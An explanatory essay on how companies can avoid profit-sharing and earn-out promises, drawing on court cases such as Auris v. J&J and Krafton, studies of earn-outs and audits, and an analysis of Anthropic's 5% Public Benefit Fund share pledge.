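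Fox objected that its contracts ruled out punitive damages. Three months later a Los Angeles judge agreed and cancelled them, leaving about $50 million (Associated Press, *Judge tosses $128M damages in 'Bones' profit dispute*). The two sides settled that September on undisclosed terms. Without the punitive damages, Fox owed little more than the money it should have paid originally, plus interest and fees. Limiting damages this way makes it more likely that a company will profit more from breaking a contract than from honoring it.

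In a case similar to the one over *Bones*, Disney had to pay $319 million over *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fox hit with $179-million judgment in dispute over profits from ‘Bones’*. The British company that created the quiz complained that Disney had sold the show for too little to its own network, ABC. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fox Ordered to Pay $179 Million to ‘Bones’ Actors, Producers* (2019) notes that such disputes have become common as companies make more shows for their own channels and streaming services.

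Profit participants usually have a contractual right to an audit. An auditor can find a licence fee in the ledger within days, but showing that the fee is too low means comparing it with what an unrelated broadcaster would have paid. In *Bones*, proving that required a lawsuit in which senior executives had to testify, and Lichtman did not believe them.

Consolidated accounts would have solved only part of this problem. Fees between the studio and Fox's network would have cancelled out within the group, but those with Hulu would not have fully cancelled out because Hulu, like the joint venture in which Maple holds 30%, had other owners.

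### Paying for a company in two parts

Founders who sell their company often accept a similar risk. Suppose a buyer thinks a start-up is worth $60 million and its founders think it is worth $100 million. They might agree on $60 million now and another $40 million, called an earn-out, if sales reach a target within three years. *Earnouts in mergers and acquisitions* (Dahlen, 2024), a review of 64 papers, explains that earn-outs are meant to bridge differences in valuation when one side knows more than the other.

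After the sale, though, the buyer runs the business, and reaching the target will cost it $40 million. Founders therefore try to get an efforts clause, which is a promise about how hard the buyer will work towards the target.

### Johnson & Johnson's two robots

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a Californian start-up developing surgical robots, in April 2019. J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached ten milestones, eight for regulatory approvals and two for sales. The largest approval payment was $400 million, due if a six-armed robot called iPlatform was cleared for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021. If approval had come a day late, the sellers would have received none of that $400 million, whereas OpenAI's warrant gains value gradually above its threshold.

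J&J was already developing its own surgical robot, Verb, and Auris worried that Verb would compete with its robot. Auris therefore negotiated unusually strong promises, described in the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024). J&J had to pursue the regulatory milestones with the efforts it usually gave a "priority" device. It could not act with the intention of avoiding a payment, or even consider the cost of a payment when making decisions.

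Four days after the deal closed, a J&J executive drafted a plan to compare the two robots. Auris reassigned more than 80 people to prepare iPlatform, a prototype only months old, for the comparison with the more mature Verb. Surgeons completed seven test procedures with each robot, and J&J decided that iPlatform was the better choice.

J&J then combined the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. Within a year, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left. J&J also insisted on seeking approval first for gastric bypass, a complex operation that would help sell its surgical instruments. Auris had wanted to start with a simpler operation that it could get approved sooner.

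J&J's own emails made it hard to argue that all of this was ordinary business, even though developing two robots at once is expensive and a combined one might have sold better. When the chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot had a lower valuation than the two separate ones, the head of the devices division replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", and Gorsky let the plan go ahead.

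In April 2020 J&J reduced the value of the milestones in its accounts to zero, which added $983.6 million to its reported profit. It shelved iPlatform at the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

J&J blamed technical problems with iPlatform, but Judge Will found that Auris's engineers had expected these problems and could have solved them. She ruled that J&J had broken its promises about iPlatform, though not about Auris's other robot, Monarch. She also found fraud over one $100 million milestone. Gorsky had described it as almost certain without telling Auris that a patient had died in a study of the J&J device the milestone depended on.

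### Pricing milestones that nobody reached

To set the damages, the court had to estimate what J&J would have paid if it had kept its word. Both sides had estimated the chance of reaching each milestone around the time they signed. Averaging the two sets of estimates gave 75% for the first iPlatform milestone, worth $400 million, and 80% for five others worth $750 million in total:

0.75 × $400 million + 0.80 × $750 million = $900 million

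Another $61 million for the fraud, plus interest, brought the award to $1.01 billion. A distributor suing over a lost windfall could use the same method only if the AI firm had written down an honest estimate and the distributor could obtain it.

J&J appealed, and Delaware's Supreme Court reduced the award in January 2026. The milestones called for a "510(k)" clearance, a fairly quick procedure for devices similar to one already on sale. A few months after the deal closed, the US regulator said that new surgical robots would have to use a different procedure. Will had held that J&J's implied duty of good faith required it to pursue that procedure. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, LeGrow (2026) disagreed about the first milestone, because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it in the contract.

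The sellers lost $300 million because the contract named one approval procedure. They kept the damages for the later milestones because iPlatform could have used the quicker procedure again once it had its first approval. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to the sellers' lawyers, Selendy Gay (2026).

J&J therefore owed $600 million, before interest and the fraud damages, for milestones that it and Auris had jointly valued at $900 million when they signed the deal.

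### Two cases that sellers lost

In *Himawan v. Cephalon* (2024), the former owners of a small drug company sued its buyer, Cephalon, for abandoning a treatment for an inflammatory disease of the oesophagus after a disappointing trial. Their contract required "commercially reasonable efforts", defined as what another company with similar resources and expertise would do, taking costs into account. It otherwise gave Cephalon complete discretion. The sellers lost because they could not show that such a company would have continued.

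*Lazard Technology Partners v. Qinetiq* (2015) depended on the buyer's motive. The contract barred Qinetiq, a defence company, from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting" the earn-out. Delaware's Supreme Court held that avoiding the payment had to be at least part of Qinetiq's reason for acting, and that merely knowing its decisions would make the earn-out target harder to reach was not enough. The sellers also argued that an implied duty of good faith restricted Qinetiq further, but the court refused to add a protection they had failed to negotiate.

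| Case | What the buyer promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auris | Efforts suited to a priority product, and no decisions based on the cost of the earn-out | Sellers won about $811 million |
| Cephalon | Efforts that a similar company would make | Sellers lost |
| Qinetiq | No diverting or deferring revenue in order to reduce the earn-out | Sellers lost |

The strong wording in the Auris contract helped, but so did emails in which J&J discussed the contingent payment. A more careful company might have left no such record.

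### When an extra dollar of sales costs three

A buyer's temptation to miss a target depends on how sharply the payment rises. In 2021 the South Korean games publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earn-out of up to $250 million. According to Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Krafton owed $3.12 for each dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, until the payment reached its limit at revenue of about $150 million.

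For sales between those two figures, Krafton lost at least $2.12 on every extra dollar, even if those sales cost it nothing to make. Krafton would do far better if the studio's next game came out after the earn-out period ended. By comparison, the Windfall Clause would take at most 50 cents of an extra dollar.

The founders had protected themselves by keeping control of the studio, including the right to decide when to release its games. In 2025, when Krafton forecast that *Subnautica 2* would trigger the earn-out, its chief executive asked ChatGPT how to take over the studio, Fortune (2026) reported. Krafton then locked the studio out of its own publishing platform and dismissed its three leaders, saying the game was not ready.

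Once the sellers sued, Krafton dropped that explanation and claimed instead that the two founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data. In March 2026 Judge Will ruled that these new reasons were pretexts and that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, with authority to release the game, and extended the earn-out period by the time he had been away. She left any money damages for a second phase of the case. Restoring control meant the court did not have to guess what the game would have earned, but that remedy was available only because the sellers had originally kept control.

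### How often buyers pay

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how buyers usually behave, since sellers rarely sue a buyer who has paid. SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers after deals close, has broader figures from a 2025 study, summarised in *How to Structure an Earnout in an M&A Sale*, a guide by the software vendor Peony. Sellers received an average of 21 cents for each dollar of possible earn-out. About 59% of deals paid something, and those paid roughly half of the maximum. If all earn-outs were the same size, the average across all deals would be about 30 cents on the dollar, so the larger ones presumably paid a smaller share. Sellers and buyers disputed 28% of earn-outs.

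A low payout does not show that buyers cheated. Founders tend to be optimistic, and a buyer may agree to a generous earn-out because it doubts that the business will reach the target.

*Do earnouts create the right incentives?*, a peer-reviewed study of deals completed between 1998 and 2017, looked for avoidance more directly. It found that buyers pushed their earnings down during the earn-out period and paid less as a result. This was most likely in deals paid for mainly in cash. In studies of this kind, researchers typically predict a firm's normal spending and accounting adjustments from its size and growth, and treat unexplained differences as a sign of manipulation.

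Buyers did this mostly through real business decisions, such as spending more on research or advertising, and less through accounting estimates. An auditor can challenge an estimate but has little reason to object to an advertising campaign that took place. Some of the extra spending may have been innocent, though, because combining two companies is expensive and the costs fall in the same years as the earn-out.

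Other evidence suggests that most buyers behave after closing much as they expected to. Accounting rules require a buyer to estimate what an earn-out will cost and update the estimate later. *Earnouts in Corporate Acquisitions* (2018) compared estimates at closing with later ones and found no significant difference. Duff & Phelps' *2012 Contingent Consideration Study* found that the median estimate after a year was 107% of the original, with large rises about as common as large falls. If buyers often decided after closing to avoid paying, their estimates should have fallen. But the buyers made these estimates themselves, and a buyer that planned from the start to miss the target could have started with a low one.

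Together, the studies suggest that some buyers hold results down to reduce what they owe. They don't show how much of the unpaid 79 cents is due to avoidance rather than to failed products and ambitious targets.

### Who would sue for the public?

The Auris sellers stood to gain more than $2 billion, enough to justify a case with 1.5 million documents, 32 witnesses and more than five years of litigation. The Auris and Unknown Worlds sellers also had people inside the business. Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, worked at J&J after the sale, watched the contest between the robots and later testified about it. The head of Unknown Worlds was still running the studio when Krafton acted against him. The *Bones* claimants worked in television and could afford specialist lawyers. Buchwald's award was much smaller, but he had lawyers willing to take his case, which cost more than he won.

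A member of the public who would have received $50 from an AI firm's pledge has no reason to hire a lawyer. A distributor of the payments could sue on everyone's behalf, but it would have no staff in the firm's meetings and might never learn that the firm had delayed a product or licensed a model too cheaply.

The distributor might also have to reconstruct decisions that managers made twenty years earlier. The Auris sellers sued about 18 months after the deal closed, and even then some of Gorsky's text messages were missing because he had forgotten that his phone deleted them automatically.

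## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund: pledging shares instead of profits

A pledge of shares avoids many of these disputes, because the recipient owns part of the company and nobody has to calculate a profit. If managers spend heavily on research, the share price reflects what investors think that research is worth.

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed to go public, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and that it could address problems such as AI's effects on workers. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

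When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, 5% of the company was worth about $48 billion. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), which made the same 5% worth $75 billion.

### Where the 20% comes from

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. The fund accounts for only a quarter of that. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written audit of the announcement, attributes the rest to the co-founders' personal pledges and to employees' donations that the company matches.

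All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each was worth about $3.7 billion, apparently based on Anthropic's earlier valuation of $183 billion. If nearly all of that was Anthropic stock, each owned about 2% of the company, and 80% of their combined stake was about 11%. Anthropic has issued many shares since then, so the figure is probably lower now, but still likely much larger than the fund's 5%. The founders' pledges are apparently not legally binding, so a large part of the 20% depends on whether they choose to follow through.

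The founders would keep control of Anthropic even if they gave the shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no right to profits. Founders who donate most of their ordinary stock will keep that vote but have less of their own money tied to the share price.

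### The vote and the listing

Anthropic did not specify the baseline in its October announcement. It said it would give more details about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months, and on 26 October the recipients and governance were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the offering closed the next day. It is unclear whether stockholders had approved the fund by then. If they had not, the founders can probably approve it themselves, because their special share carries a majority of the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but could not stop them, because their shares carry no vote on general matters (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Requiring stockholder approval therefore does little to protect outside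 investors who dislike the fund, and investors who want it cannot push it through if the founders change their minds.

### A company that holds its own shares

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, so the pledged shares will belong to Anthropic's own subsidiary. Nobody outside the group benefits until the subsidiary gives the shares away or sells them and donates the money.

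Suppose Willow, an invented AI firm, has a business worth $95 billion and 950 million shares, so each share is worth $100. It issues another 50 million shares to a subsidiary. Outside investors still hold the original 950 million shares and together still own the whole business. If the subsidiary never does anything with its shares, the investors lose nothing.

If the subsidiary sells the 50 million shares to new investors and donates the proceeds, a billion shares now divide up the same $95 billion business, and each is worth $95. The original investors have lost $5 a share, or $4.75 billion in total, and the charities have gained $4.75 billion. (In practice Willow's share price would start to fall earlier, as soon as investors believed the donation was coming.)

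Consolidated accounts likewise treat a subsidiary's shares in its parent much like shares the parent has bought back, and a dividend on them would only move cash within the group. Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, so the fund would add nothing to anyone's voting power.

### What "every 50%" means

The fund's growth rule could mean two things. If the threshold rises by half of the baseline each time, the board can add 2% when the company is worth 1.5 times the baseline, and again at 2 and 2.5 times. If each threshold is instead 50% higher than the previous one, the board can add 2% at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline.

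If V is the company's value and B is the baseline, the number of steps is

simple: (V / B − 1) / 0.5

compound: log(V / B) / log(1.5)

with both results rounded down. The table assumes that the board grants every increase and the fund keeps all its shares.

| Company's value | Fund's stake, simple reading | Fund's stake, compound reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the baseline | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
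| 4 times | 17% | 11% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

If the baseline were $1 trillion and Anthropic's value quadrupled, the stake would be worth $680 billion under the simple reading and $440 billion under the compound one. The compound reading is more plausible for very large increases, because under the simple reading the fund would be entitled to 101% of the shares at 25 times the baseline unless the stake were capped.

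The baseline may matter more than the formula in the next few years. If the baseline is the May valuation of $965 billion, the first step comes at about $1.45 trillion, which Anthropic passed when it priced its shares. In that case, the board could already add 2%, worth about $30 billion at the offer price. If the baseline is the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering, the company would have to reach $2.25 trillion before the board could add the 2%.

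The rule also needs a way to measure value. Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day, which implies a value of about $1.6 trillion. As with OpenAI's warrant, a rule based on a single day's price would leave room to choose the day. Selling new shares would also raise the company's total value without making existing shareholders better off. An average share price, adjusted for large dividends and spin-offs, would avoid most of these problems.

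### Why a shareholding is harder to shrink

A tenth of Anthropic's profits for the first half of 2026 could have been $160 million or nothing, depending on how profit was measured, but 5% of its shares would have been worth the same under any measure. Transfers between subsidiaries also make little difference to the shares' value, because investors value the whole group. Postponing profit matters less than it would under a pledge with an annual profit threshold, because the share price already reflects the profits investors expect later.

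Managers can depress a share price, but doing so to cheat one small shareholder hurts all the others. To reduce the value of a 5% stake by $1 billion, they would have to destroy $20 billion of the company's value, and other shareholders would lose $19 billion. Those shareholders, who include employees, pension funds and some of the world's largest companies, have lawyers and a strong motive to object, and the fund would benefit from their scrutiny without paying for it.

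A step in the growth rule gives shareholders a weak reason to prefer a slightly lower valuation. If the board always added the full 2%, the other shareholders would be better off with a valuation just below a step than with one up to about 2% above it. Above that range, they would gain from growth as usual.

A shareholding is also safer than the Windfall Clause if the firm splits, because an independent charity with 5% of the parent would also receive 5% of the spun-off company. But companies often exclude shares they hold in themselves when they distribute shares in a spun-off company, so the terms of Anthropic's fund would need to say that the fund receives its portion.

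The danger is greater when controlling shareholders can recover their losses elsewhere, as Cedar's did through Rowan, and the public cannot.

"5% of Anthropic's shares" could mean a fixed number of shares or a percentage that the company tops up. If the number is fixed, issuing new shares also reduces the fund's percentage. Zinner gives Anthropic's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it. That is about 8% of $1.5 trillion, so a fixed block equal to 5% of the company beforehand would be only about 4.6% afterwards. The fund's stake would not necessarily lose value, because the company would have $117 billion more cash. But if Anthropic issues shares every year to pay staff and buy computers, the percentage could fall a long way before the first increase.

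### What the board can leave undone

The fund's main weakness is that Anthropic can honour the announcement to the letter and still give very little away.

The additional 2% steps are at the board's discretion. If Anthropic quadruples in value and the directors decide it needs the money for computing power, the fund stays at 5% instead of the 11% it could have reached under the compound reading. With a baseline of $1 trillion, that difference would cost the public $240 billion without breaching the pledge.

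The board's composition offers some protection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so they don't become richer when the company keeps its shares. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The announcement does not require the fund to pay out anything by a particular date. Pollard and Grantham-Philips point out that the 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to an LLC. On a stake worth $75 billion, that rule would require payouts of $3.75 billion a year.

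The fund is also unlikely to receive cash from its shares soon. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends", and any dividends on the fund's shares would come from Anthropic anyway. To donate cash, the fund would normally have to sell shares. At the offer price, its stake would be worth nearly as much as the $93.5 billion of stock sold in the public offering, so it would have to sell gradually to avoid pushing the price down. It could instead give shares directly to charities and let them decide when to sell.

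If the fund does nothing, no outsider has an obvious legal right to challenge it. The fund has no contract with an independent distributor, and it is not a charity that a state attorney general supervises. Its sole owner could normally change the fund's purposes or take the shares back, unless the owner has bound itself in some other way. Anthropic's ordinary stockholders could object, but they benefit if the shares are never distributed.

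There is a small exception because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated mission. Once such a company is listed, Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of its stock sue to enforce that duty, so a wealthy supporter of the fund could bring a case. But the law gives directors wide latitude in how they balance these interests, and a judge would be unlikely to order them to donate a particular number of shares.

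### Flexibility and its critics

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. A charity would find it hard to send money to everyone in an industry that AI had disrupted, because it generally has to show that its payments serve a charitable purpose. Katherina Rosqueta, who runs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that LLCs give companies "a lot more flexibility and latitude". That flexibility is an advantage because nobody knows which workers AI will affect, or when.

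Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, also welcomed the commitment but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed that their business skills would make them good at philanthropy. He recommended giving to existing, effective nonprofits. He said he would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what the fund was doing.

Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, said the announcement reflected "an intention to do things in the future" more than an act. He also warned that payments outside traditional charity put a company in a "gray area", because it is harder to say how the public benefits. Anthropic could, for example, give unemployed workers free training on Claude and count the cost as a public benefit, though the training would also bring it customers.

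The tax rules support Mittendorf's first point. They do not treat Anthropic's transfer of shares to the LLC as a gift, so Anthropic can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity. A future deduction might encourage Anthropic to give eventually, but it is worth little to a company without taxable profits.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by trying to win public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that the company was preparing for a record share sale as public opinion turned against AI. The timing fits Marcus's suspicion, but Anthropic could want good publicity and still be sincere about the pledge.

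Marcus is partly right about disclosure. An LLC does not have to publish the kind of annual return that American charities do. But Anthropic, as a listed company, now publishes accounts that include its subsidiaries. A $5 billion gift would appear in them as an expense, as Anthropic's matching of employees' donations already does, although the accounts might not name the recipients.

Mittendorf's description is the most accurate for now. As the Willow example showed, moving shares into a subsidiary costs the other shareholders nothing until the shares leave the subsidiary. The commitment will become hard to break only when someone outside Anthropic holds the shares or has a right to them.

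### Are cash and shares the same?

Some people argue that it makes no difference whether a firm promises cash or shares, because the firm can convert one into the other. Suppose Willow owes the public $1 billion when its shares trade at $100. It can hand over 10 million new shares, which the recipient can sell for $1 billion, or sell those shares itself and hand over the cash. Existing shareholders lose the same amount either way. If Willow instead owes 10 million shares but would rather use cash, it can buy them on the stock market.

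This is true of a payment due today, if the shares trade at a fair price and the sum is too small to move the market. It applies reasonably well to a listed company like Anthropic, which raised more than $100 billion within a few days, but less well to a private company whose shares are sold only occasionally.

A pledge of profits and a pledge of shares can be worth different sums. If Willow promises 5% of its profits and then reinvests everything, it owes nothing, however valuable it becomes. A recipient with 5% of its shares would grow richer along with the other shareholders.

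A promise to pay cash in 2040 also requires the public to trust the managers of 2040, who may try to avoid paying. An independent body that receives shares in 2026 can keep them until 2040 without anyone's permission, and no court has to decide whether to order their delivery. Anthropic's fund lacks this advantage as long as its shares stay inside the group.

A pledge that lets the firm choose between cash and shares when payment is due favours the firm, because its managers know more than investors do. Suppose a training run has secretly failed, and Willow's share price will halve when the news comes out. Willow would prefer to pay now with 10 million shares that will soon be worth only $500 million. If the run has secretly succeeded, Willow would prefer to pay cash.

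### SpaceX shares and a public wealth fund

Elon Musk has promised to give SpaceX shares to children. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that he repeated the pledge on 19 October, the day after Anthropic's announcement. If the children received the shares outright, his plan would go further than Anthropic's in one respect, because he could not take the shares back or decide how the children spent the money. So far, though, he has only made a promise, and he has not specified the number of shares. He would also choose recipients by age, whether or not AI had harmed them, whereas Anthropic's fund could in principle direct its money to workers who had lost their jobs.

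In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay its returns directly to the public. A pledge from a single firm leaves the public dependent on that firm's success. If Anthropic gives away 5% of its shares and a rival then captures the market, the public owns 5% of the losing company. A fund with 5% of every leading AI company would own part of the winner too, and would be largely unaffected if profits moved from one of those companies to another. It would still miss profits that moved to a new firm outside the fund, and someone would need the authority to make every company take part.

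## Contract terms and audits that make evasion harder

A fund with a stake in every leading AI firm would need government backing, but a single firm that wants to make a believable promise has to rely on its contract. Most of the terms it would need already exist, because lenders, tax authorities and company founders developed them for dealing with people who owed them money and kept their own accounts.

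| Term | Gap it closes | Where it is in use | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from audited group accounts, with listed adjustments | Choosing a convenient measure; fees between group companies | Loan agreements, earn-outs | A second calculation every year | Judgements, such as how long a chip lasts |
| Group defined by control and common ownership | Spin-offs and sister companies | American tax law | Companies that did nothing wrong may owe money | Owners who gradually sell their shares |
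| Market prices for related parties | Cheap licences to friends of the firm | Transfer pricing rules | Valuers and long disputes | Technology that nobody else sells |
| Totals over several years | Moving profit between years | Australia's rent tax | Early losses delay payment | Spending that never stops |
| Rates without jumps | Holding profit just below a threshold | Income tax | Less revenue from the largest profits, if the rate is flat | Splitting, if the rate still rises |
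| Minimum payment from revenue | Spending all the profit | Australia's cap on deductions, patent licences | Falls on firms that make losses | Disputes over what counts as revenue |
| Final date | Endless postponement | Loans, OpenAI's warrant | Payment may fall due in a bad year | Profit earned afterwards |
| Duties on buyers and licensees | Selling technology to a firm that never signed | Bonds, open-source software | A lower price for the technology | Staff who leave and build something similar |
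| Outside consent to changes | Weakening the pledge later | Bonds | Mistakes are hard to correct | An outsider who depends on the firm |

A list of adjustments would settle many questions about Anthropic's accounts, such as whether to deduct matched donations or a change in the value of convertible notes. American loan agreements often also freeze the accounting rules at the date of signing, so a new rule cannot change what the borrower owes. A pledge could freeze some estimates too, for instance by treating every chip as lasting five years. Even if that estimate proved wrong, the firm could not change its payment by revising it.

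Common ownership is harder to define. Until 2018 the United States taxed company profits in brackets, and companies controlled by the same five or fewer people had to share one set. That rule would miss a spin-off from a listed company, because a listed company has thousands of shareholders. A contract could instead keep any spun-off company bound and still count its profit towards the group's total. But after ten years of share trading, the two companies might have quite different owners, and each would owe more because the other had done well.

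The definition of a related party has a similar problem. It has to be wide enough to cover a buyer that the firm's shareholders partly own, as Cedar's shareholders partly owned Rowan. But a few index fund managers hold more than 5% of most large American companies, so a 5% ownership test would make nearly all of those companies related to one another.

Basing payments on totals over several years removes the incentive to delay profits, but it can do so by lowering what every firm owes. If the Windfall Clause applied its brackets to two-year totals, a firm that earned $5 trillion and then $1 trillion would owe about $176 billion, the same amount it would owe under annual brackets if it evened out its profits. Collecting the $495 billion due under annual brackets without evening out would also require higher rates or lower thresholds. Splitting would still reduce payments unless the rate were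 flat from the first dollar.

Bond contracts usually forbid a company to sell nearly all its assets unless the buyer takes on the debt. Some open-source software licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same terms. An AI firm could likewise promise that every buyer or exclusive licensee of a model will sign the pledge. A buyer that knowingly helps a firm break a contract can be liable for the loss, but a court might protect one that didn't know about the promise, so the firm should publish the pledge prominently.

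Profit-sharing contracts could also borrow their consent rules from bonds. Under a 1939 American law, a majority of bondholders generally cannot take away another holder's right to payment on the due date. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is weaker because it requires advance notice of only a few kinds of change. But an outsider with a veto could demand money for agreeing to a sensible correction, so the contract could let an arbitrator approve changes that don't reduce the expected payment.

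### A share of revenue or a share of profit

Aspen, an invented AI firm, loses money in its first year, makes a small profit in its second and is very successful in its third. The table compares three pledges, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Profit | 10% of profit | 3% of revenue | The larger of 10% of profit and 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | –5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
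| 2 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Total | 150 | 40 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Total if Aspen spends its third-year profit on research | 150 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The first two pledges raise the same amount if Aspen does nothing to avoid them. If it spends its third-year profit on research, the profit pledge loses almost 90% of its value and the revenue pledge loses nothing.

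But the revenue pledge takes $600 million from Aspen in a year when it is already losing $5 billion, so investors who thought they were paying for computers are partly paying the public. The share of profit that a revenue pledge takes is

revenue rate / profit margin

In the second year Aspen's margin is 10%, so the pledge of 3% of revenue takes 30% of its profit. In the third year the margin is 50% and the pledge takes only 6%. A revenue pledge therefore takes a larger share of profit from a struggling firm than from one with a windfall. It also discourages useful business. Aspen would turn down a $100 contract that cost it $98 to supply, because it would owe $3 on a profit of $2.

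Governments that tax oil and mining use both kinds of base. In a 2026 presentation on windfall taxes, Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin estimate that income taxes and similar payments make up about 40% of what governments collect from the industry, entitlements to part of the output about 35%, and royalties about 15%. They also find that the companies' consolidated profits rise by about 1.5% when commodity prices rise by 1%, which makes a profit share appealing to anyone hoping to share in a boom.

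Adding a small revenue minimum to a profit pledge is a reasonable compromise for a young firm. It costs Aspen only $200 million in the bad year, but it protects only part of the money, because Aspen can still cut its total payments from $4.7 billion to $1.5 billion by spending more. A 3% minimum would guarantee at least $4.5 billion however much Aspen spent, but the payments would again be a burden in bad years.

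### What an ordinary audit checks

An audit gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules and contain no material misstatement. Auditors often treat about 5% of profit before tax as material. For Aspen's third year, when its true profit is $40 billion, that is $2 billion, so an auditor could approve accounts that understate profit by almost that much. Under a flat 10% pledge, the public could lose nearly $200 million. If Aspen owed 10% only on profit above $39 billion, it would owe $100 million, and understating profit by $1 billion would eliminate the payment.

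The auditor also reports to the shareholders, who keep whatever the public does not receive. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the accounts to buy its shares. An auditor would probably owe no duty to the beneficiaries of a pledge either, unless it had agreed to report to them.

A pledge should therefore include funding for an accountant to write a separate report, addressed to the distributor, that checks the pledge calculation and uses a much smaller limit for errors. The accountant could confirm that the calculation includes every company in the group, that Aspen applied the listed adjustments, and that December's sales are recorded in December. They could also search for payments to companies that Aspen's managers own. But they could not confirm that spending $40 billion on research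 was a good decision. Film auditors have had similar trouble proving that a licence fee was unfair.

Even a separate report is of limited use if the firm chooses the accountant and can replace one who causes trouble.

### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make evasion harder comes from an experiment in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. On paper, the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator ban auditors who submitted false reports.

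Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audit system had largely failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and used all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

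- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

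Duflo and colleagues could then compare auditors' readings with repeat readings at both groups of plants. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boiler chimneys, suspiciously many of the auditors' figures fell just below the legal limit:

| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

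Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported that a reading met the standard 29% of the time. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. This held even when the researchers compared the same audit firm's work at both kinds of plant, which suggests that the firms already knew how to measure pollution.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty.

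In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now chooses the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

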